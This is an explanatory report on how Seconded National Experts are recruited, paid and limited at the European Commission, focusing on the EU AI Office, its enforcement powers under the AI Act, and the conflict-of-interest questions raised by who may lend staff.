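# Seconded National Experts and the staffing of the EU AI Office

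## What are the AI Office and a Seconded National Expert?

A Seconded National Expert (SNE) is a specialist whom a national administration, or sometimes a university or research body, lends to the European Commission, the European Union's executive, for a limited time. SNEs work in the Commission's departments alongside its own staff, but their home employer continues to employ them and pay their salaries. In May 2024 the Commission asked the EU's member states for 20 SNEs for its new European AI Office.

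The AI Office supervises the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since August 2026 it has been able to investigate and fine them. *Why work at the EU AI Office?*, a Future of Life Institute guide for job applicants, contrasts the Office with the AI safety institutes of the United States and Britain, which cannot force a company to take corrective measures. An SNE in the Office may help supervise some of the world's largest technology firms while being paid by someone other than the Office.

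### Origin and structure of the AI Office

On 24 January 2024, the Commission decided to set up the AI Office, as Eunews' *Brussels, office created to coordinate European policies on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported the same day. The office now enforces the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, quotes the Act's definition of the office as a "function" of the Commission. The Commission's general rules on borrowed experts therefore apply to anyone another body lends to the office. Those rules are in Commission Decision C(2008) 6866 of 12 November 2008, as amended (the SNE Decision).

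The office belongs to the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT or DG CNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported that the Commission formed it from DG CONNECT's former Department A. On 29 May, Kroet (2024) reported in Euronews that its head was Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997 who was already the Commission's director for AI. The office was to have five units, and the Commission still had to recruit more than half of the planned staff.

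The AI Office now has six units. The original five cover regulation and compliance, AI safety, excellence in AI and robotics, AI for societal good, and AI innovation and policy coordination. The sixth covers AI in health and life science. *The European AI Office*, on data.europa.eu, already listed it a year after the office's launch, and the European Commission's page *European AI Office*, updated after May 2026, lists the same six. The office also has an adviser for international affairs and a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose appointment the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

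Much of this structure has little to do with enforcement. The office also promotes the use of AI in European industry and public services, and it takes part in international talks. An SNE who works on AI for societal good may never work on a case against a company. The Regulation and Compliance unit (A2 in DG CONNECT) hires people for enforcement work. The AI Safety unit holds much of the technical expertise. In a reply to Parliament, the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the unit had over 40 of the office's staff of about 140, most of them with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

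### Models, systems and who enforces what

The AI Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models. An AI system is a product that takes inputs and generates outputs with some autonomy, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is a trained component that can do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Marcelin's examples come from OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral.

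The Act classes some GPAI models as having systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A model enters this class when it reaches a defined level of capability or when the European Commission designates it. Under the Act's 2024 text, a model is presumed to have reached that level if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The harms the Commission is concerned about include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

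Every provider of a GPAI model must document certain information about it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models and assess the risks. The Commission alone enforces these duties, and it does so through the AI Office rather than national authorities.

Article 113 of the Act made the duties binding from 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to investigate model providers, order corrective measures and impose fines since 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An expert who arrived in the summer of 2024 could have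 completed a two-year secondment before the office had the power to fine any model provider.

AI systems, by contrast, were mainly a national matter until the summer of 2026. Each member state has to name a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test high-risk systems before they go on sale, and a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market and can impose fines. Many governments were slow to name these authorities. Marcelin noted that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 member states.

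### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, has since moved part of the work on systems to Brussels. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union adopted it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

Under the new Article 75(1), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the system's provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the GPAI model the system is based on. The Office is also the sole supervisor of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act. These exclusive powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation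 introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

If OpenAI offers a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both the chatbot and the model. If an unrelated start-up builds a tutoring program on the same model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the program.

National authorities still supervise AI systems in several sensitive fields, even where one company made both the model and the system. They supervise systems in products that fall under EU product-safety laws, such as medical devices, and systems that serve critical infrastructure. They also supervise systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, explains most of these exceptions in plain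 terms. Descriptions from before the summer of 2026, including Marcelin's, follow the Commission's proposal and do not list these exceptions.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, enforces the Act where EU institutions themselves use AI.

Much of the enlarged remit has no practical effect yet, because the Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. For now, the office checks the systems it supervises against the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules, which for example require a chatbot's provider to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. Two new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, covering systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

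The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to appoint experts, investigative teams and auditors from national authorities for its work on AI systems, if the authority concerned agrees (Article 75a(7)). The article contains no rule on secondment or pay, so people appointed this way need not be SNEs.

### Kinds of Commission staff

An SNE works alongside several kinds of Commission employee, but their legal positions differ a good deal.

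| Kind of staff | Who employs them | Who pays the salary | How long they may stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | The Commission | The Commission | Permanently |
| Temporary agent | The Commission | The Commission | Usually for a set period |
| Contract agent | The Commission | The Commission | Usually six years at most |
| SNE | The home employer | The home employer | Normally four years at most |

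Officials are the permanent civil service. The Commission hires temporary agents to fill vacant posts for a set time or to do highly specialised work. It hires contract agents for administrative and manual tasks, or to add capacity in fields where it has too few officials. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a job notice for an administrative assistant in unit A2, describes a contract agent's position. The first contract runs for one year, and the Commission may renew it up to a total of six years. The basic salary depends on experience and is subject to an EU tax, and those who qualify also receive allowances. One likely task was to help recruit the lawyers and technical specialists the office needed for its new work under Article 75, so the AI Office was still hiring on the Commission's own payroll in August 2026.

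An SNE has no employment contract with the Commission. Most SNEs receive a subsistence allowance from the Commission, a flat-rate sum towards living costs, but "cost-free" SNEs receive no allowances from it. When the secondment ends, the expert usually returns to their home employer.

### Why the source of the salary matters

A contract agent in unit A2 gets instructions, pay and contract renewals from the Commission. An SNE in the same unit also takes instructions from the Commission, but depends on the home employer for salary, promotion and a future post. Even if that employer gives no orders, an expert who expects to return to a ministry in two years may hesitate to recommend a step the ministry would dislike.

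Some employers that lend experts to the AI Office could have a stake in its decisions. A French ministry that lent an expert, for example, would have an employee inside the body that supervises the models of Mistral, a leading French technology company. Other member states might prefer strict enforcement against foreign firms, or lenient enforcement if those firms employ many people on their territory. Universities have different interests, since some take research money from AI companies.

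The Omnibus removed some AI systems from the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. It also requires these authorities to assist the AI Office and lets them ask the office to look into a suspected breach. The office must tell them within four months whether it will act. An expert seconded from one of these authorities could therefore have to assess a request from colleagues they will later rejoin.

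Secondment can also give the home employer useful knowledge. The AI Office collects confidential material about how companies build and test their models. Secrecy rules can forbid an expert to pass documents to the home employer, but the expert will still return with a good idea of how the office's staff think and where they lack evidence. A government may value that knowledge even if it never tries to influence a case.

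None of this is evidence that any lender has influenced the office, and staff paid by the Commission also have outside ties. A contract agent whose six years are running out has to find another job, and the companies the office supervises are among the obvious employers for someone who knows AI regulation. An SNE from a public administration has a post to go back to, so the lender's salary may protect at least against pressure from industry.

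## How does a secondment to the Commission work?

The SNE Decision, the European Commission's *Commission Decision laying down rules on the secondment to the Commission* (2008), sets the terms of a secondment from the vacancy notice to the expert's return home. The Commission adopted it in French only, and it took effect on 1 January 2009. The Spanish foreign ministry publishes an unofficial English version, which has no legal force but includes a 2010 amendment, Decision C(2010) 544.

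The Decision was still in use in 2026. The University of Zagreb Faculty of Law's *SNE recruitment*, a vacancy text from February 2026, cites it as the act that governs the secondment. The European Commission's *Protection of your personal data* (2022), a privacy statement that the Commission was still sending to candidates in June 2026, refers to the Decision "as amended". Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, applies the Decision to its own SNEs' 2026 allowances in *Adjustment of subsistence allowances for SNEs*. None of these documents mentions a replacement.

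Most powers over secondments belong to the Commission's personnel department, now the Directorate-General for Human Resources and Security (DG HR).

### From vacancy notice to application

A department may take SNEs only if the Commission's annual decision on staff and administrative spending provides for them. DG HR sends the vacancy notices to the permanent representations (the member states' embassies to the EU), which pass them on to ministries and other public bodies at home.

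The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (12 December 2025), available on the Polish government's website, offered a 24-month secondment with allowances. The post was in a unit of the Commission's justice department in Brussels and was due to start in the second quarter of 2026. To explain the rest of the procedure, this section uses the example of an official in a Warsaw ministry who wanted the post.

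Charalambous (2026), who heads the DG HR unit for selections and secondments, told the permanent representations in a letter of 15 July 2026 that the Commission would consider only applications sent by a representation, so candidates could not apply to a unit directly. They had to write their CV in English, French or German on the standard European form and name the department and unit they were applying to. They normally had two months to apply, but one month for some posts.

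Lithuania's ambassador to the EU, Aleksiejūnas (2026), for example, forwarded the letter to national bodies in *Dėl naujų darbo skelbimų persiuntimo*, with a single sentence of explanation. The European Commission's (2026) table of that month's vacancies lists each secondment's starting date, length and place, whether it comes with allowances, and which countries' candidates may apply. Some posts were open only to candidates from member states, while one in the defence industry and space department was also open to candidates from Norway.

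Norway belongs to the European Free Trade Area (EFTA), whose secretariat forwards applications from its members. Intergovernmental organisations forward those of their own staff.

The SNE Decision sets no criteria for which applications a permanent representation must forward. A government could hold back a qualified candidate, for instance because her ministry cannot spare her, and the Commission might never learn that she wanted to apply. The existence of this formal power is not evidence that governments use it to favour candidates who share their views.

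### Conditions on the candidate

The Warsaw official would have to meet these conditions on the day the secondment starts:

- **Experience:** at least three years in administrative, legal, scientific, technical, advisory or supervisory work, at a level comparable to that of EU administrators. For highly specialised posts, the level of EU assistants is enough.
- **Time with the home employer:** at least 12 months, either as a permanent official or on a contract.
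- **Nationality:** that of an EU or EFTA country, or of a candidate country that is negotiating accession and has a secondment agreement with the Commission. DG HR can make exceptions.
- **Languages:** a thorough knowledge of one EU language, and a satisfactory knowledge of a second as far as the work requires it.

Her employer also has to qualify. A ministry does so automatically, while a university or research body needs special permission.

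These are minimum conditions, and a notice can set stricter ones. The text on the University of Zagreb's site required Croatian as a mother tongue and a thorough knowledge of English, and only experience at administrator level counted.

The SNE Decision requires only three years of experience and leaves each department to judge whether a candidate knows enough about the subject. The 12-month rule is more restrictive, because it makes it hard for an employer to recruit someone just to send them to Brussels. A ministry that wants to lend a specialist in AI models must already have employed that person for a year.

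### Selection and the exchange of letters

Article 3 of the SNE Decision requires an open and transparent selection procedure and leaves the details to DG HR. According to the Commission's privacy statement, DG HR checks whether each candidate is eligible, then emails eligible candidates' CVs and application forms to the unit that advertised the post. That unit and the department's personnel staff review the applications and choose among them. Selection panels interview candidates and record their assessments in evaluation grids, which DG HR can consult.

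The Commission must also take geographical and gender balance into account. If one nationality is heavily over-represented among the SNEs of a department, or of the Commission as a whole, DG HR must take corrective measures. The Decision does not specify the measures.

Once the unit has chosen an expert, the Director-General of DG HR authorises the secondment, which takes effect through an exchange of letters with the permanent representation. The expert is not a party to the exchange. The letters fix the initial length of the secondment, the place the expert comes from and the place where she will work. For a cost-free SNE, they also state that the Commission will pay no allowances.

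Before the Warsaw official can start, her ministry must also certify that it will keep her pay at its current level and that she will remain in the Polish social security system. The Commission department must describe her intended duties to her and the ministry, and both must confirm in writing that they know of no reason she should not carry them out. Some departments also require security clearance.

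She then starts work on the first or sixteenth day of a month. The Commission's rules on working hours, sick leave and annual leave apply to her, and she normally works full time. The Commission may grant her up to two extra days of leave a year to visit her ministry, if the ministry gives good reasons.

### How long a secondment may last

The first period lasts from six months to two years. The Commission and the home country may renew it one or more times, up to a total of four years. Each renewal requires a new exchange of letters, so the permanent representation is involved every time. After four years, DG HR may exceptionally allow up to two more if the department concerned requests it and the needs of the service justify it.

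If the Warsaw official began a 24-month secondment on 1 June 2026, her first period would end on 31 May 2028. She could ordinarily stay until 31 May 2030 at the latest, or until 31 May 2032 in exceptional cases.

An expert who has completed four years or more must wait at least six years before a new secondment to the Commission. If the official left at the end of May 2032, she could not return as an SNE before June 2038. Someone who leaves before completing four years can return without the wait, but only for the unused part of the four years, plus any exceptional extension. After 18 months on secondment, for example, an expert would have 30 months left.

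The six-year gap does not prevent the Commission from hiring a former SNE. Under Article 4, if an expert receives a Commission employment contract when their secondment ends, the length of that contract affects when they can be seconded again.

A "national expert in professional training" is a national civil servant on a traineeship of three to five months. If the traineeship took place in the six years before the secondment, the Commission also deducts it from the six-year maximum.

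The Commission may also suspend a secondment if the expert or the home employer asks in writing and the employer agrees. The allowances stop during the suspension, and the time does not count towards the limits.

### Who can end it early

The Commission or the home employer can end a secondment at three months' notice, and Article 10 does not require either to give a reason. The expert can also leave at three months' notice, but only if both consent. The Warsaw ministry could therefore recall its official even if she and the Commission both objected.

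In exceptional circumstances, a secondment can end without notice:

- The home employer may recall the expert at once. The English version of the Decision limits this to cases where the employer's "essential interests" require it. The binding French text, the European Commission's *Décision de la Commission relative au régime applicable aux experts nationaux détachés* (2008), asks the employer to justify the recall by "l'intérêt du service", the needs of its service, which looks like an easier test to meet.
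- The Commission and the home employer may jointly release an expert who asks to go for personal or professional reasons.
- The Commission may dismiss the expert if she or her employer breaks their obligations under the Decision. These include the employer's duty to keep paying her and to maintain her status as an official or contract employee.

An expert has two months to complain to DG HR about a Commission decision that harms her. If DG HR does not reply within four months, the complaint counts as rejected. This procedure does not cover decisions that follow directly from something the home employer decided, so it would not help an expert whose ministry had recalled her.

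The power to recall an expert is the home employer's strongest means of influence under the SNE Decision. Using it could also hurt the employer, because the Commission would notice a recall in the middle of sensitive work and can refuse that employer's candidates in future.

At the end of a normal secondment, the Commission pays for the journey home. If the official's next post is in another city, it pays for the journey there instead, up to the cost of the trip back to Warsaw. The Decision requires the ministry to keep her in its service during the secondment, but has no rule on which post she should get afterwards.

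### Who pays what

| Cost | SNE with allowances | Cost-free SNE |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Home employer | Home employer |
| Pension and social security | Home employer | Home employer |
| Daily and monthly subsistence allowances | Commission | Not paid |
| Travel at the start and end of the secondment | Commission | Not paid by the Commission |
| Official trips during the secondment | Commission | Commission |

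The subsistence allowance has two parts. The daily allowance is the same for everyone in Brussels and Luxembourg, and the Commission pays it for every day of the week, including holidays and leave. The monthly allowance rises with the distance between the place of origin and the place of secondment. The place of origin is normally where the expert was working for the home employer when the secondment began.

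Under Article 17, the allowances may not be treated as pay from the Commission. They do not depend on the expert's salary, seniority or actual spending. The Commission deducts any similar allowance the expert gets from elsewhere, unless the home employer makes a justified request for it not to. If a Warsaw ministry paid its official an extra €500 a month for living abroad, the Commission would normally pay her €500 a month less.

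New experts receive their first 75 days of allowances in advance as a lump sum. At 2026 rates, this includes about €13,550 in daily allowances. If the secondment ends within those 75 days, the expert has to return the amount for the remaining days.

### What the Commission pays for an official from Warsaw

Warsaw is roughly 1,160 kilometres from Brussels in a straight line, which puts the official in the band for distances above 800 and up to 1,300 kilometres. At the rates in the 2008 Decision, she would have received:

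- €119.39 × 365 days = €43,577.35
- €358.14 × 12 months = €4,297.68
- Total: €47,875.03 a year

The rates follow the salaries of EU officials automatically, so the 2008 amounts are long out of date. A message to the member states, the European Commission's *Adjustment allowances / adaptation indemnités* (2025), raised them by 3% from 1 January 2026. The official would now receive:

- €180.65 × 365 days = €65,937.25
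- €541.91 × 12 months = €6,502.92
- Total: €72,440.17 a year

This is 51% more than in 2008, without adjusting for inflation. Over a two-year secondment, the allowances would come to about €144,900 if the rates stayed the same. The ministry pays her Polish salary on top of that.

Distance makes only a small difference to the total:

| Distance from place of origin | Monthly allowance, 2008 | Monthly allowance, 2026 | Both allowances for a year, 2026 |
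|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–150 km | €0 | €0 | €65,937 |
| Over 150 km | €76.74 | €116.11 | €67,331 |
| Over 300 km | €136.42 | €206.42 | €68,414 |
| Over 500 km | €221.71 | €335.47 | €69,963 |
| Over 800 km | €358.14 | €541.91 | €72,440 |
| Over 1,300 km | €562.80 | €851.57 | €76,156 |
| Over 2,000 km | €673.67 | €1,019.33 | €78,169 |

Eligibility for the allowances depends heavily on where the expert lived and worked before the secondment. Article 17 grants them on the same conditions as the expatriation allowance for EU officials, set out in Article 4 of Annex VII to the EU's Staff Regulations. For a post in Brussels, someone who has never been a Belgian national must not have habitually lived or mainly worked in Belgium during the five-year period ending six months before the secondment starts. Work in Belgium for another state or an international organisation does not count against the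 expert. Current and former Belgian nationals must have lived outside Belgium for the previous ten years, for reasons other than work for a state or an international organisation.

The official who has spent her career in Warsaw meets this condition. A colleague who worked for a Brussels consultancy until two years ago would not, and could lose the whole €72,440. A Polish diplomat already posted to Brussels could still receive the daily allowance, since she was working there for the Polish state, but probably not the monthly one, because Brussels would count as her place of origin. A Belgian civil servant who has always lived in Belgium would receive neither allowance.

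### Cost-free SNEs

A cost-free secondment comes without allowances or travel money but otherwise follows the same rules as any other, including those on time limits and termination.

Article 2 allows cost-free secondments from public administrations and intergovernmental organisations under an agreement or exchange programme with the Commission. DG HR may also authorise them case by case, after considering the expert's origin, the requesting department, the geographical balance and the work planned. Cost-free SNEs count in the annual decision on staff, so a department cannot take an unlimited number of them.

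The Commission advertises cost-free posts alongside the others. Its July 2026 table of vacancies included one in the agriculture department. Its November 2025 table, which covered posts for early 2026, included one in DG CONNECT, the department that contains the AI Office (European Commission, 2025). Both posts were for 24 months in Brussels.

In a cost-free post, the Warsaw official would spend a year in Brussels without the €72,440. Her ministry would have to make up the difference, or she would have to live on her Polish salary. Cost-free posts therefore suit experts who already live near Brussels, and governments with money to spare or a strong interest in having someone in a particular unit. The vacancy tables show that the Commission offered these posts, but not who took them or what their employers paid.

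### How many SNEs the Commission has

The Commission had 1,050 SNEs on 31 December 2024, not counting linguists, according to the Council of the EU's *Geographical data of staff in EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2025). The table does not show whether this total includes cost-free SNEs. The current total may differ, as there is a newer count from 31 December 2025, listed in the Austrian Parliament's register as *Geographical data of staff in the EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2026).

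The Commission has around 33,000 permanent and contract employees, according to its *Commission staff* page. That makes about one SNE for every 31 employees. The EU's diplomatic service, which is much smaller, had 561 SNEs at the end of 2024, and the European Parliament's administration had 29.

SNEs are more common in some parts of the Commission than in others. They make up about 10% of staff in sensitive areas of the departments for home affairs, financial services and taxation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report*. The article summarises an audit, the European Court of Auditors' *EU Civil service* (2024), which focused on staff with EU contracts and covered SNEs only where the institutions used them to address a specific problem, such as a lack of expertise.

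The Council's table also lists the SNEs by nationality. France had 149 and Germany 146, followed by Spain with 95, Italy with 94 and Greece with 90. These five countries accounted for 55% of the total. Greece had far more SNEs relative to its population than the other four. Poland had only 23 SNEs, or 2.2% of the total, although it has 8.3% of the EU's population.

Money does not explain this pattern well. The allowance does not depend on national pay levels, so it adds proportionally more to a Polish civil servant's income than to a Danish one's. Yet Denmark, with less than a sixth of Poland's population, had 40 SNEs. The residence condition may help explain why there were only 14 Belgians.

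These figures show the expert's nationality, which may differ from the employer's country. A Greek citizen lent by a German ministry would appear in the table as Greek, so the figures are only an approximate guide to which governments lend staff.

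## Which employers may lend staff, and can industry be one of them?

The Council's figures give the nationalities of SNEs but not the kind of employer that lent them. Article 1 of the SNE Decision limits which employers can lend staff. Public administrations and intergovernmental organisations qualify automatically, while universities, research organisations and other public bodies need special permission. Companies and trade associations ordinarily cannot lend staff, but the Commissioner responsible for personnel can make exceptions, and the text does not exclude companies from these.

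### How an employer qualifies

The European Commission's definition of a public administration covers ministries, the services of governments and parliaments, courts, central banks and the offices of local authorities. So a data specialist from a city council qualifies on the same terms as one from a ministry.

Regulators may need a derogation, meaning special permission, to lend staff. The vacancy text on the University of Zagreb Faculty of Law's site gives "an agency or regulatory institute" as an example of an employer that needs one. A market surveillance authority for AI that is legally separate from its ministry may therefore need permission to lend an inspector, although the ministry would not.

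The Director-General of DG HR grants this permission case by case. The Commission must have a temporary need for specific expertise, and the employer must fit one of two descriptions. It can be an independent university or research organisation that does not aim to make profits for redistribution. Otherwise it must in fact be part of the public sector, which means meeting three conditions:

- It is attached to a public administration, and a law or regulation created it.
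- Its resources come mainly from public funding.
- Less than half of its activity competes with other public or private bodies on the market.

These three conditions do not apply to universities and research organisations. A private university funded by tuition fees and donations could qualify if it is independent and does not pay out profits to owners. The SNE Decision does not define "independent" or cap income from companies. DG HR can clarify how it applies the criteria, and sends any such guidance to the permanent representations.

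The permanent representation must also give DG HR the facts it needs to judge whether the employer qualifies. The government that forwards an application is therefore the Commission's main source on this question. That government may know the employer well, but it may also want its candidate accepted.

If an employer fails these criteria, the Commissioner responsible for personnel may still admit it "exceptionally" if the interest of the service justifies it. The Commissioner must report regularly to the Commission on the use of this power. The Decision does not require a report to the European Parliament or the public.

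The vacancy notices do not mention the Commissioner's exception. The Zagreb text mentions only administrations, intergovernmental organisations, public-sector bodies, universities and independent research institutes. The European Commission used the same wording in an autumn 2025 notice for unit A4 of DG CONNECT. Its privacy statement for candidates is narrower still, describing SNEs simply as employees of administrations or intergovernmental organisations.

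According to the preamble to the SNE Decision, the employer test exists "to ensure that the Commission's independence is not compromised by private interests". This helps explain why profit matters so much in the criteria. A non-profit university has no shareholders who could gain from a Commission decision, but it may have corporate donors, which the criteria do not mention.

### Experts from companies before 2009

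The Commission used to accept company employees openly. Its *Beschluss der Kommission über die Regelung für zur Kommission abgeordnete nationale Sachverständige* (2006), the German text of the previous rules, expressly covered experts from the private sector and from non-profit organisations. Article 3 allowed private-sector secondments only where the Commission temporarily needed specific knowledge, and the Director-General for personnel had to authorise each one. The rules set no test for the employer's ownership, funding or legal form. The Commission could exchange letters directly with the employer, so a company did not necessarily have to go through its country's permanent representation.

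In 2008 two German journalists, Sascha Adamek and Kim Otto, brought these secondments to public attention in their book *Der gekaufte Staat* ("The Bought State"). Hoedeman (2008), in *Conflicts of Interests in the EU*, put the number of SNEs on the payroll of private firms at 33. ALTER-EU's *Bursting the Brussels Bubble* (2012) gives at least 34, 14 of them German. Hoedeman was writing on behalf of ALTER-EU, a coalition of campaign groups, trade unions, academics and public affairs firms that wants stricter rules on lobbying.

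The Commission had 1,132 SNEs in early 2007, according to *The Compound machinery of government*, an academic study of its staff. About 3% were company employees, most of whom worked in the departments for research, for energy and transport, and for enterprise and industry. The companies included Audi, Deutsche Telekom, the gas company Edison, the accounting firm KPMG and the coal company Ruhrkohle.

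Some of them worked on matters in which their employers had an obvious stake. ALTER-EU describes a KPMG manager who worked on a directive on company taxation, and a Ruhrkohle employee who helped write a policy paper on the future of coal. The paper stressed coal's contribution to a secure energy supply and promised money for technology to reduce its carbon emissions. The Commission created a serious conflict of interest by assigning them this work, though these examples do not establish how far either text would have differed if an official had written it.

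ALTER-EU also reports an anonymous former SNE's account of his secondment from a private firm. The German transport ministry had sent him to Brussels, where he could draft directives as though he were an EU official. He thought the EU had benefited from his expertise and his employer had gained a good deal from his contacts and what he learned about an issue of great interest to the firm.

The most prominent and least certain case in ALTER-EU's account is that of a manager at the chemical company BASF who joined the Commission's enterprise department in 2001. ALTER-EU says he belonged to a working group on REACH, the EU's chemical safety law, and presents him as one of the private-sector SNEs. But the coalition's press release *European Commission Fails to Act Against Conflicts of Interest* (2008) calls him a "temporary administrator", so he may not have been an SNE. The spokesman for Günter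 Verheugen, the Commissioner in charge of the department, denied that the manager had taken any part in preparing the draft law, while ALTER-EU says there are clear indications that he had.

The Commission's 2006 rules had a separate article on people from the private sector, so ALTER-EU is wrong to say that none of the Commission's schemes for temporary staff was designed for them. In 2008, Hoedeman asked whether the Commission had known about these people and approved them. The article bears on that question, because the Director-General for personnel was supposed to have approved the secondment of anyone who arrived under the 2006 rules.

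### How the Commission ended the practice

Siim Kallas, the Commission Vice-President responsible for staff, stopped new secondments from outside the public sector, then phased out the existing ones. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that Kallas had put new ones on hold in January 2008 after questions from the European Parliament. The Commission's departments received formal notice only in June.

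The public knew little of this at first. On 5 March 2008 the Commission published a paper on professional ethics that did not mention the secondments. The next day ALTER-EU called on it to announce formally that the practice would end and to disclose all recent cases. Kallas then ended the remaining private-sector secondments by the end of the year, just before the SNE Decision took effect.

In May 2007 a private-sector lawyer in Athens applied for several secondments, and his selection was still under way when the policy changed. The Commission's trade department interviewed him on 16 January 2008 and soon afterwards told him that it had accepted him, subject to a final decision. It warned him not to resign before he had a firm offer. He resigned anyway in March and went to Brussels to look for a flat. That same month, the personnel department refused to authorise his secondment.

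The European Ombudsman closed the case in March 2010 with a finding of maladministration, because the Commission had not properly informed all the departments concerned of the new policy. He had earlier also criticised the Commission for turning the lawyer down as a matter of principle when its own rules still allowed secondments from the private sector. He suggested that the Commission pay at least €1,000, but it declined.

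The Commission also pointed out that the lawyer's resignation would have disqualified him in any case, because he no longer had an employer who could second him.

German ministries had also taken in company employees, in much larger numbers. According to ALTER-EU, the federal audit office found that more than 20% of these outside experts had helped draft legislation relevant to their employers. This is stronger evidence than the individual stories from Brussels, although it comes from a different system.

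Germany responded with rules in 2008 that barred outside experts from drafting laws and from working in areas that concerned their employers' business, and normally limited their stay to six months. The Commission barred most companies from lending staff at all. It also limited SNEs' duties, but those limits apply to every SNE, regardless of employer.

### The remaining exception

Nina Katzemich of the German campaign group LobbyControl, who wrote the chapter on secondments in ALTER-EU's book, regards the Commissioner's power to make exceptions as a loophole. In her view, everything depends on how one Commissioner interprets the interest of the service, and the European Parliament has no control over the result. She asks what would happen if most Commissioners came to think company experts were useful.

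The European Ombudsman read the text the same way. In a footnote to his 2010 decision, he observed that the SNE Decision does not completely exclude experts from the private sector. His reading carries some weight because he was not campaigning on the issue and the point did not affect the outcome of the complaint.

The power also has a plausible use unrelated to lobbying. A public laboratory might fail the test for a public-sector body because it does slightly more than half its work in competition with others. The Commissioner could admit one of its engineers without allowing companies in general to lend staff. However, the Decision does not limit the exception to employers that narrowly fail the test.

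The Commission does not appear to have published any of the Commissioner's reports, or any figures on how often it has accepted experts from employers that do not qualify automatically. ALTER-EU wrote that all the private-sector secondments had ended, but its statement covers only the first years under the new rules. Public sources do not show whether a company has lent the Commission an SNE since then.

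The Council of the EU's secretariat, which supports the meetings of national ministers, has somewhat different rules. *Council Decision (EU) 2015/1027* (2015) likewise allows independent non-profit universities and research organisations to lend experts with case-by-case permission. It has no further exception for employers that fail the test, so private companies cannot lend experts to the secretariat.

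The Council's rule on public bodies may be looser than the Commission's. It covers any employer that counts as public sector under its own national law, so a state-owned company could qualify in one country but not in another. Under the SNE Decision, the same company would have to meet the Commission's three conditions wherever it was based, and would probably fail them if it earned most of its money from customers.

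Even ECSEL JU (2014), a research partnership between the EU and the electronics industry, repeated the Commission's wording on private interests in its own secondment rules. Like the Commission, it required SNEs to come from public administrations or intergovernmental organisations.

### Five possible lenders to the AI Office

The employers below are hypothetical, and the results are based on the wording of Article 1. DG HR may have guidance that would change some of those results.

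The French economy ministry could lend an official to the AI Office without special permission, even though it also wants French technology companies to do well. The employer test protects the Commission from private interests, and a government's interest in its own industry does not count as private. A ministry is the kind of employer the Decision prefers, even if it shares many of a company's aims in a particular case.

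Suppose an AI company provides 80% of a university laboratory's budget, including the grant that covers one researcher's salary. If the researcher's contract is with the university, the university is the employer. It needs DG HR's permission to second the researcher, but it can meet the criteria as an independent non-profit institution.

A university researcher whose salary is funded by a company can still meet the employer test, because the SNE Decision sets no condition on where the university gets the money. DG HR could still refuse, since it decides case by case and might doubt that the university is independent. The written confirmations about the expert's duties are a separate safeguard against conflicts of interest.

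The result would be the same if the company funded only the researcher's own project and the state provided the other 99% of the university's income, because the test applies to the institution as a whole. The source of an expert's own research money is not part of the test, although it may matter much more to that expert's judgement than the university's overall funding does.

Many research institutes earn part of their income by solving technical problems for companies. If an institute's €100 million budget consists of a €40 million state grant and €60 million from contracts with industry, it cannot qualify as a public-sector body, because most of its resources are private.

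An institute with little public funding may still qualify as a research organisation, since that category has no minimum share of public funding. The institute must be independent and must not aim to distribute profits. It can spend a surplus on new equipment, for example, but paying dividends to shareholders would disqualify it, whatever its work or clients.

If the proportions were reversed, with €60 million from the state and €40 million from industry, the institute could also qualify as a public-sector body, provided that a law or regulation had created it, it was attached to an administration and less than half of its activity competed on the market. This last condition concerns activity rather than income, but the Decision does not specify how to measure activity. Staff time and revenue could give different answers.

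A trade association of AI companies may be non-profit, but it is neither a research organisation nor part of the public sector, so it could lend staff only if the Commissioner made an exception.

Two kinds of related body are harder to classify. If the association set up a non-profit research institute with its own staff, the institute could apply as a research organisation, and the outcome would depend on whether DG HR considered it independent of its founders. Some chambers of commerce, such as those in Germany and Austria, are established by law and collect compulsory fees from businesses. The SNE Decision does not settle whether such fees count as public funding.

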